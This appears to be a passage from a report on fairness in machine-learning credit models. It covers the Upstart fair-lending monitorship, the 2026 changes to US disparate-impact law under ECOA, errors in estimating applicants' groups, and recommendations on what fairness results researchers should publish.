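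Lenders have a similar problem with rejected applicants, whose outcomes are missing. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Their method estimates default risk from the funded loans and applies the estimates to all applicants. The method works only if the recorded features explain which applications were funded. They tested it with simulated defaults, so they knew every applicant's outcome. Judging models on funded applicants alone made the disparities look smaller than they were.

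### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart is a US lending platform that uses machine learning and unusual data, including applicants' education, to approve and price loans. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm divided each group's approval rate by a comparison group's and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate. The ratio for Black applicants, compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, was below 0.90.

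The monitor then trained many alternatives with different input variables and training settings. Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score, where lower is better. The monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points for the current model's average score, and decided to recommend an alternative only if its average error was at most 10 points higher than the current model's. It focused on two models.

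| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 raised the approval ratio to at least 0.90 for every group, but it exceeded the 10-point limit. Model 2 reduced the disparity for Black applicants more than any other model within the limit, and predicted defaults as well as the current model did. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished.

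Upstart rejected the 10-point limit. Upstart instead compares two models on the same subsets of data and tests whether the difference between them is real. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records Upstart's argument that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible because the investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter. The current model was built to do well on the accuracy score, so a lender that insists on an equal score will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". The two sides never agreed on the limit, although Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations.

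Upstart has the better test of whether one model is worse than another. Suppose the current model's errors on five subsets are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The alternative is clearly worse, yet its average of 105 is within one standard error (7.1 points) of the current model's 100.

A standard error also doesn't measure how large a loss a business can bear. With nine times as much independent data, Upstart's standard error would fall from 10 points to about 3.3, and Model 2 would fail the test even though neither model had changed. The monitor calculated that using 15 subsets instead of five would lower the limit to about 5 points, though it considered that figure too narrow.

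But the monitor was right to ask whether the loss matters to the business, because that is the legal question. Its other evidence addresses this more directly. In a separate experiment, an alternative model's error was 8.9 points higher than a baseline's on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The researchers had used later data to choose the alternative's variables, which may have helped it. The profit estimates may instead favor the current model, because they assume its predictions are exactly right even though it overpredicted defaults.

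A tolerance set in advance, in terms of profit or defaults, would be easier to defend than either side's test. Some lenders already have something similar. A lender that keeps using a model until its accuracy has dropped by 5% can't easily claim that the same drop makes an alternative unacceptable.

### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, no longer recognises this test under ECOA. On April 22, 2026, it issued a rule, with an effective date of July 21, that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The rule also states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB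 and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers asked a federal court to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

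The rule covers only ECOA. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and Congress wrote the test into employment law. States also have their own rules. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. A lender may still need to search for alternatives, depending on the product and the state.

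### Using group membership, and doing without it

US law also restricts which debiasing methods a lender can use. Relman Colfax explains that, with limited exceptions, ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid using a protected characteristic as a variable in a credit model. The ban also covers close proxies, which are variables that are useful only or mainly because they correlate with the characteristic. So Cruz and Hardt's recipe is of little use to a US lender, however well it performs. Similarly, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

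Lenders have an exception for special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups on better terms. Lenders could define those groups by race or sex, but the CFPB's April rule prohibits using race, color, national origin or sex in this way.

By contrast, a lender searching for a less discriminatory alternative needs group membership to measure each model's disparity, but the chosen model never receives it, so two applicants with the same features get the same decision. Some lenders object even to this kind of rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association is suing over the rule, which it says pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

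A lender that wants to select a model by fairness may not know which groups its applicants belong to. Han and colleagues note that measuring group fairness requires group labels for at least the validation and test data. US mortgage lenders collect these labels from applicants, but there is no similar public data for personal loans, car loans or credit cards. The Upstart monitor had to estimate applicants' groups, and left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates were too unreliable.

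Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 51% of another, a ratio of 0.85. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and they are approved at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the measured rates are 58.2% and 52.8%. The measured ratio is 0.91, so the model passes a 0.90 test it should fail. If the lender knows the error rate, perhaps from a voluntary survey, it can correct the gap. Here the measured gap of 5.4 points is 60% of the true one, so dividing by 0.6 recovers the 9 points. If the errors are related to creditworthiness, the correction is more complicated.

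### What to report

Since no rule suits every use, researchers should publish enough results for readers to apply their own. They should also choose one rule before seeing any test results and describe it precisely. For a floor, they should say whether a model that exactly meets it qualifies, and whether it applies to each run or to the average. For DTO, they should give the ideal point and the scale. They can report results under other rules too, as long as readers can tell which one was chosen in advance.

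Readers also need the validation and test results for every model, including the dominated ones, because anyone who picks a model from a published test frontier is selecting on test data.

The tuning budget should cover the number of settings, runs and computing hours for each method and for the ordinary model. If a method with 1,000 models beats one with 50, a reader with all the results can repeatedly draw 50 at random from the 1,000 and see how often that method still wins.

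For the fairness measure, the checklist in *Fair Enough* covers the number of people in each combination of class and group, the metric, and whether the calculation uses scores, gaps or ratios. It also includes how the researchers combined the values over groups and classes, and why. Readers who prefer another measure need more information. Most of it is in a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how many people of each true class received each prediction. These are the counts for the most accurate rule in the loan example.

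| Group | Would repay, gets loan | Would repay, refused | Would default, gets loan | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

A reader can use these eight numbers to calculate the accuracy, the TPR gap, the parity gap and the worse-off group's accuracy. A reader who thinks a default costs 1.4 times what a repaid loan earns can also calculate the profit, which equals the profit from 40 repaid loans.

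With $G$ groups and $C$ classes, each model needs $G \times C^2$ counts. On four-group BIOS that is $4 \times 28^2 = 3{,}136$. A method with 50 settings, five runs of each, and results on both the validation and test sets needs 500 times as many, or about 1.6 million. At four bytes each, they take up about 6.3 megabytes, which is small enough to include. In medical data, however, a count of one or two may identify a patient, so researchers may have to leave the counts out or restrict access to them.

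Confusion matrices describe fixed decisions, so readers can't use them to calculate AUC or loss, or to try new thresholds. For two classes and two groups, publishing the counts at 100 thresholds takes only 800 numbers per model. Readers could then approximate AUC and apply Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing to the results.
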